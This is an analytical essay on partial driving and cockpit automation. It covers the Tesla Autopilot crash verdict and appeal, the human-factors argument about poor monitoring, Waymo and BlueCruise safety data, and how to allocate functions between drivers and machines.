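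Marketing was an issue in an American case about a Level 2 car. In April 2019, George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for it. His car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found both McGee and Tesla at fault and put Tesla's share at 33 percent, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tesla was to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

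Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video that the judge mentioned before the trial. In the video, which Tesla later turned out to have staged, the company told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A company that tells customers this can less credibly claim that its instructions to pay attention were clear.

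In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the case is still pending. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon reply that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

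The punitive damages are the most disputed part. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that they have no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't follow, because a company can contribute less than a driver to one crash and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, for instance by misleading thousands of other drivers. The foundation also argues that Tesla did not behave that badly, which is a separate question.

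Business groups have a broader objection. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *benavides v tesla inc* (2026) describes a brief urging the court not to impose a duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Without such a duty, a carmaker that knew its drivers were monitoring badly could leave out a better attention camera as long as its competitors did too. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues instead that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). That argument is strongest for features like the camera because, although drivers can try to stay attentive, only the manufacturer can change what every car does when their attention fails.

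## Whether to automate something because it can be automated

A carmaker choosing an attention camera has already made the bigger decision to sell a system that a driver has to watch. Carmakers usually sell such systems because they work most of the time and customers like them. Human factors specialists have asked for decades whether those reasons are enough.

### Who asked the question

By 1980, microprocessors had become so small and cheap that engineers could automate many of the things pilots did by hand. Wiener and Curry wrote that year that the question for the airline industry was now whether engineers should automate a function, rather than whether they could. They suspected that cockpit automation might already have passed its best point. They also called the question "age-old" in their profession.

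They saw three forces behind cockpit automation: technology, safety and economics. Safety and economics are goals, whereas better technology only makes goals easier to reach. A cheaper processor is therefore a reason to reconsider what to automate, but it doesn't show that automating a given task would do any good. The economic force was strong. An analysis of one large US airline had found that saving 3 percent of its fuel could raise its profits by 23 percent, and automation could easily save that much.

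Young and Stanton ended their 1997 paper on car automation with the same question and credited it to Parasuraman's 1987 paper. They used no quotation marks and gave no page number, so the wording may be their own. Parasuraman set out to consider three topics concerning monitoring and workload, and the question isn't among them. *What to Automate* (2013) cites his paper, along with two others, for the finding that automation can unexpectedly reduce efficiency, performance and safety. That finding is a good reason to ask the question, but it isn't the question itself. Wiener and Curry are the safer source because they asked the question in 1980.

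Young and Stanton then changed the question to "how we might, given we probably will". They assumed that companies would automate and asked researchers to improve the result.

Writers outside human factors had raised the issue too. In 1967, the systems theorist Hasan Ozbekhan complained that technological societies act as if "can" implies "ought", reversing Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers should not do certain jobs, such as a judge's or a psychotherapist's, even if they could, because those jobs call for human understanding. His objection would apply even to a machine that never failed, whereas the human-factors objection depends on how often machines fail and how people respond.

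### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the human-factors argument runs as follows.

1. When a machine takes over most of a task but still needs supervision, the person who used to do the task becomes a monitor.
2. Monitors miss some of the machine's failures.
3. When they notice a failure, they often take over too late or badly.
4. The machine will sometimes fail.
5. The harm from failures that nobody corrects in time may be greater than the benefit of the automation.
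6. Therefore, the fact that a machine can do a task is not enough to justify giving it the task.

Engineers can build plenty of things that nobody should use. The psychology of monitoring matters here because it identifies a risk that ordinary testing misses. An engineer who tests a steering system for 10,000 miles learns how often it fails. To learn how often those failures will cause crashes, she would have to test it with drivers who have had months to get used to it.

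The argument doesn't support a general ban on automation, because its conclusion is only that the harm *may* be greater than the benefit. A machine that seldom fails can be worth having even if the person monitoring it does so poorly. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still approve of automation in a chemical plant where problems develop over several minutes, or of a coding agent whose work a developer can test and undo.

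The same facts about people can even favour more automation. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, discusses a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When an alarm warned the pilots that they were close to the ground, they immediately began an emergency climb, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft. Inagaki argues that the crash could have been avoided if the aircraft had retracted the brakes automatically when the pilots applied full thrust. It's hard to think of a reason to want full thrust and speed brakes at once, so this correction would rarely be wrong. The pilots also had no time to check their settings.

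### Automation that has saved lives

One objection is that automation has a good safety record. Wiener and Curry themselves praised the ground-proximity warning for preventing crashes, and thought it was clearly worth having despite pilots' complaints about its false alarms.

They also distinguished between automating the control of a process and automating the monitoring of it. Designers can do either one and leave the other to a person. A ground-proximity warning automates monitoring and leaves the pilot to fly and to respond to the warning, a division that suits both machine and person. Its success doesn't show that pilots are good at monitoring an autopilot, so it doesn't refute the argument.

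Automated monitoring has problems of its own. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and cautions on a Boeing 707 and 455 on a 747, and many people in the industry thought pilots could no longer absorb them all. One fault can also set off many alarms, some of them misleading.

Automation can also lead to the mistake it is meant to prevent. In 1979, a twin-engined Nord 262 took off from Los Angeles with a device that detects a loss of engine power and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag. Designers had added it partly to keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine in a hurry. A hydraulic hose in the device broke, causing the blades to turn edge-on on the right-hand engine, which was working normally. The crew then shut down the left-hand engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, killing people on board. Investigators later learned that the device had often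 gone off by mistake on this type of aircraft.

Even so, the fall in major airline accidents that Strauch described came while cockpits were becoming more automated. If Wiener and Curry meant that further automation would make flying more dangerous, that hasn't happened. But the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from automation, or that every automated function helped. Terrain warnings could prevent many accidents while an autothrottle with confusing modes caused a few, and the total accident rate would still fall.

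### Is poor feedback the real problem?

Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the harm critics blamed on automation came from poor feedback, which better design could fix.

One of his examples comes from a captain's 1987 report to NASA. At 35,000 feet, the flight engineer noticed that the fuel in one tank was dropping although he was feeding the engines from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin. While he was gone, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, and the first officer switched off the autopilot. The aircraft tended to roll because it was leaking fuel and had become about 2,000 pounds heavier on one side. The autopilot had been correcting for the imbalance without alerting the crew.

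Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had given control to the first officer instead. The captain would still not have been in control, but the first officer, unlike the automation, would probably have remarked that he had to keep correcting more and more against a growing pull. The crew would then have looked for the cause.

Another example involved no automation. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer called out that they were too low, but got no answer. He didn't find this strange, because the captain, who was also the airline's president and had just hired him, rarely answered. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between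 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

This shows that people can also monitor another person badly. It supports Norman's claim that automation isn't the only cause of poor monitoring, but it also strengthens the claim that monitors miss failures. Wiener and Curry had said that people detect an incapacitated colleague much better than any machine does. People can be better at this than the available machines and still miss the problem often enough for aircraft to crash.

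Norman's remedy would work best when the machine can measure that something is wrong. An autopilot can measure how hard it is steering, so it could have reported the fuel leak, or the failing engine on the 747 that later went into a dive. But a car can't report a stopped vehicle that it hasn't recognised. Better feedback would also have done little for the drivers on the Swedish test track who saw the obstacle and waited for the car to avoid it. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to present feedback well, and that adding more alarms was a good example of what not to do.

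Where Norman is right, his objection changes the remedy but not the conclusion. Engineers can build an autopilot that flies well but doesn't show its corrections, and by his own account they shouldn't install it in that form. He wrote that designers should make such systems either more intelligent or less so, because a machine of intermediate intelligence can take over the normal work but can't handle every abnormality.

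In later writing on cars, Norman said he had argued that automation was "most dangerous when it was mostly there", because supervisors would come to expect it to work. He concluded that designers should automate a task fully or not at all. Norman wrote that an airline crew may have minutes to respond to an emergency, while a driver might have one second.

That rule is too strong. Partial automation can be safer than manual operation if the machine fails seldom enough, and Norman's own suggestion of an autopilot that reports its corrections would also be partial automation. Wiener and Curry had made a similar but more careful guess, that moderately reliable equipment may be the most treacherous, because operators expect trouble from unreliable equipment and rarely need to step in when equipment is very reliable.

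### Rescues that nobody records

Sidney Dekker, who with Hollnagel criticised the idea of complacency, has long argued that people keep imperfect systems working as well as making errors, and accident files leave this out. With the leaking aircraft, for example, the engineer's remark led the crew to the leak. NASA learned of the incident only because the captain chose to report it, and nobody knows how many similar rescues go unreported.

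Experiments don't have this gap, because researchers count the failures that monitors catch as well as those they miss. Monitors still missed many failures in experiments, so Dekker's point weakens the argument only where it relies on evidence from accidents.

Designers who want to automate human error away may overlook the accidents that people prevent, because these don't appear in accident reports. If designers remove the operator, or leave him too disengaged to notice a drop in a fuel tank, he can no longer prevent those accidents. A fair comparison would count the accidents that happen under each arrangement, since that total reflects both the errors people make and the accidents they prevent.

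### If competitors will do it anyway

Wiener and Curry thought it unrealistic to demand a halt to cockpit automation until researchers fully understood its effects. Young and Stanton's phrase "given we probably will" expresses the same resignation. If one company holds back, a competitor may sell the product instead.

This is a prediction about what companies will do, and it doesn't show that they are right to do it. It also leaves many choices open. A carmaker that feels it must offer automatic steering can still decide which roads it works on, how fast the car may go and how long a driver may look away.

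In the early 2010s, Google let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on motorways, provided they kept watching the road, but cameras in the cars showed that they didn't. One man turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a way to charge his phone, and others fell asleep. Google decided not to sell the motorway system and concentrated on cars that need no driver, a project that later became Waymo.

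Google published no count of these lapses, and a company that sells driverless rides has a reason to tell this story. Still, the case shows that a company can decide against a product it can build. One company's restraint may achieve little, though, since Tesla began offering Autopilot in 2015. Rules that bind every competitor, such as those for ground-proximity warnings, are more effective.

### Removing the monitor

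If people monitor badly, one answer is to build machines that don't need monitoring. The argument about poor monitoring doesn't apply to a car that handles its own failures and can stop safely without help. A remote operator may still answer queries from the car, but the car doesn't depend on her to notice danger.

Waymo has the best evidence that cars can drive safely without a human driver. Its cars had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by January 2025. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared the cars' crashes over those miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury and about 92 percent fewer that injured a pedestrian.

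These are large differences, and the comparison accounts for where the cars drove. But Waymo's own staff did the comparison, and the human drivers included people who were drunk, tired or in older cars. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Deaths are also too rare for 57 million miles to show reliably whether the cars prevent them. Most of the driving was on city streets, so the results provide little evidence about motorway driving, which is what carmakers mainly sell partial automation for.

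Full automation weakens the case for partial automation because it offers an alternative to driving by hand that doesn't rely on a poor human monitor. But companies usually have to test a driverless car with someone monitoring it first. Herzberg died during that stage of Uber's project. So a company that aims to remove the monitor still has to protect the public while it depends on one.

### What crash records show about partial automation

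The evidence for Level 2 cars is much less encouraging. In the IIHS study that the NTSB cited, their crash rate was no lower than that of similar cars with only crash-avoidance features.

This comparison is useful because it separates the effect of continuous steering and speed control from that of emergency braking. A carmaker that compared its newest cars with all cars on the road would mix the two effects.

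Partial automation could have an effect too small for the study to detect. Suppose drivers have the system on for 20 percent of their miles, and it prevents 20 percent of the crashes that would have happened in those miles. If crashes are otherwise equally likely on every mile, the car's total crash rate falls by only 4 percent, which is hard to detect. A moderate increase in risk while the system is on would be equally hard to detect. The result is still evidence against the claim that these systems have already made cars much safer.

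The half a billion miles of BlueCruise use that Ford cites can't settle the matter either, because the result depends on what driving we compare it with. About 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2024, so half a billion miles of average driving would involve about 6 deaths. Three people died in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, half that number. But BlueCruise works on motorways, which are safer per mile than other roads, and in recent cars, which protect people better. If such driving is half as deadly as average, we would also expect about 3 deaths without BlueCruise.

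Even this calculation favors Ford, because both crashes happened in early 2024, before its customers had driven all of those miles, and Ford may not know of every crash. Two fatal crashes are also too few to estimate a rate. A billion miles would give a larger sample, but it would still need a comparison group.

A suitable comparison group would be people driving the same model without BlueCruise, on the same motorways and in similar traffic and weather. Ford would also need to count crashes that happen just after a driver takes over, since a late takeover is one of the dangers. It could get stronger evidence by giving the feature to randomly chosen buyers and comparing all their crashes with those of the other buyers.

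### Ways of dividing the work

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a task go to the machine and which to the person. Inagaki describes three traditional methods. A designer can give each function to whichever does it better, give the machine everything it can do, or choose the cheaper option.

The best-known comparison is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited in 1951.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
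|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Remembering many facts and recalling the relevant ones | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

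Machines have improved greatly since then, so some entries are out of date. Critics also found the list too general, because a designer needs to know how well a particular person and machine do a particular task, and rarely has that information. More importantly here, the list treats a person's abilities as fixed, but handing one function to a machine can make the person worse at the others. For example, a driver who has better judgement than the machine while driving may have worse judgement than it after watching it drive for an hour.

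Designers who automate everything they can are treating the ability to automate a task as a reason to do it. The operator is left with whatever remains, as Bainbridge complained. Parasuraman and Riley called this "automation abuse", meaning automating functions without enough regard for the effect on human performance. They argued that it makes the operator's job a by-product of the automation, and that it can lead operators to rely on the machine too much or to stop using it.

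A company that automates only when it is cheaper at least has a reason for automating. But its calculation may leave out costs to other people, such as the driver of a stopped car. Including every accident would make the calculation much better, though the company would need to know how people behave with the automation.

All three methods usually assign a function permanently. Inagaki points out that pilots instead change the assignment during a flight. They normally control both the aircraft's course and height during take-off, often let the machine manage height during the climb, hand over both while cruising, and take back one or both for the descent. A designer who had to assign each function permanently to either the pilot or the machine would have only four possible arrangements, none practical.

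In Parasuraman's scheme, from *Designing automation for human use* (2000), the designer starts instead with how the automation would affect the people using it. The designer then considers how reliable the machine is, how much harm its decisions and actions could do, and how easily it would fit with other systems. Human performance is therefore part of the decision to automate, rather than something left to training afterwards.

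The criteria aren't weighted against each other. Wiener and Curry had the same problem when they listed what airlines want from a flight, including safety, comfort and low cost. Flying around bad weather, for example, makes a flight smoother but may use more fuel. They noted that to automate such a choice, designers have to state how much weight each goal gets. They also pointed out that the goals are the same whether a person or a machine flies the plane, so a designer has to show that automation serves them better.

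### Lane-centring as a test

Lane-centring continuously steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. The table applies the 2000 criteria to a hands-free version that works with adaptive cruise control on motorways.

| Criterion | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Workload | It falls sharply, on a kind of road where it is often low already |
| Situation awareness | Drivers could use the spare attention to watch traffic, or to look at a screen |
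| Complacency | A serious risk, since smooth steering gives drivers few reminders that it can fail |
| Skill | A small risk for most drivers, who still steer on other roads |
| Reliability | Good in ordinary conditions, but it can lose worn or missing lane markings |
| Cost of an error | Possibly fatal at motorway speed, with little time to respond |
| Fit with other systems | With cruise control also on, the driver has almost nothing to do |

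The workload evidence comes from Young and Stanton's four-drive experiment, in which drivers also reported less frustration when steering was automatic. That benefits someone on a long trip, even if it doesn't make her safer.

The time budget can be very short. Suppose the car is 1.9 metres wide and travels at 70 miles an hour in the centre of a lane 3.7 metres wide, which leaves 0.9 metres on each side. If the steering stops following a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres and the car goes straight on, its distance from the centre after t seconds is roughly

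(speed × t)² / (2 × radius)

This reaches 0.9 metres after about 1.4 seconds. On a straight road, a car pointing half a degree off course would take about 3.3 seconds to reach the line. Drivers in urgent takeover experiments took 2.25 seconds on average, so many would correct the drift on the straight road in time, but few would manage it on the bend. Crossing the line doesn't always cause a crash, but it can if there is another vehicle in the next lane.

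Lane-centring could also prevent crashes. If a driver falls asleep, it would keep the car in its lane, which the car may otherwise leave within seconds. But a system that steers only when the car drifts towards the line could do the same. It would leave the steering to the driver and catch her mistakes, as a ground-proximity warning does for pilots. A designer who wants lane-centring for safety therefore has to show that it prevents more crashes than this simpler system, and the IIHS comparison provides no evidence that it does.

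On present evidence, the main benefit of hands-free lane-centring is comfort. That can justify selling it if the added risk is small, particularly for people in other cars, who don't share the benefit. A carmaker could limit the risk by allowing the system only at speeds where the car reliably brakes for stopped vehicles, and by using a camera system that adds up the driver's short glances away from the road. The carmaker should then compare crash rates in cars with and without the feature, and withdraw it if cars with it crash more often.
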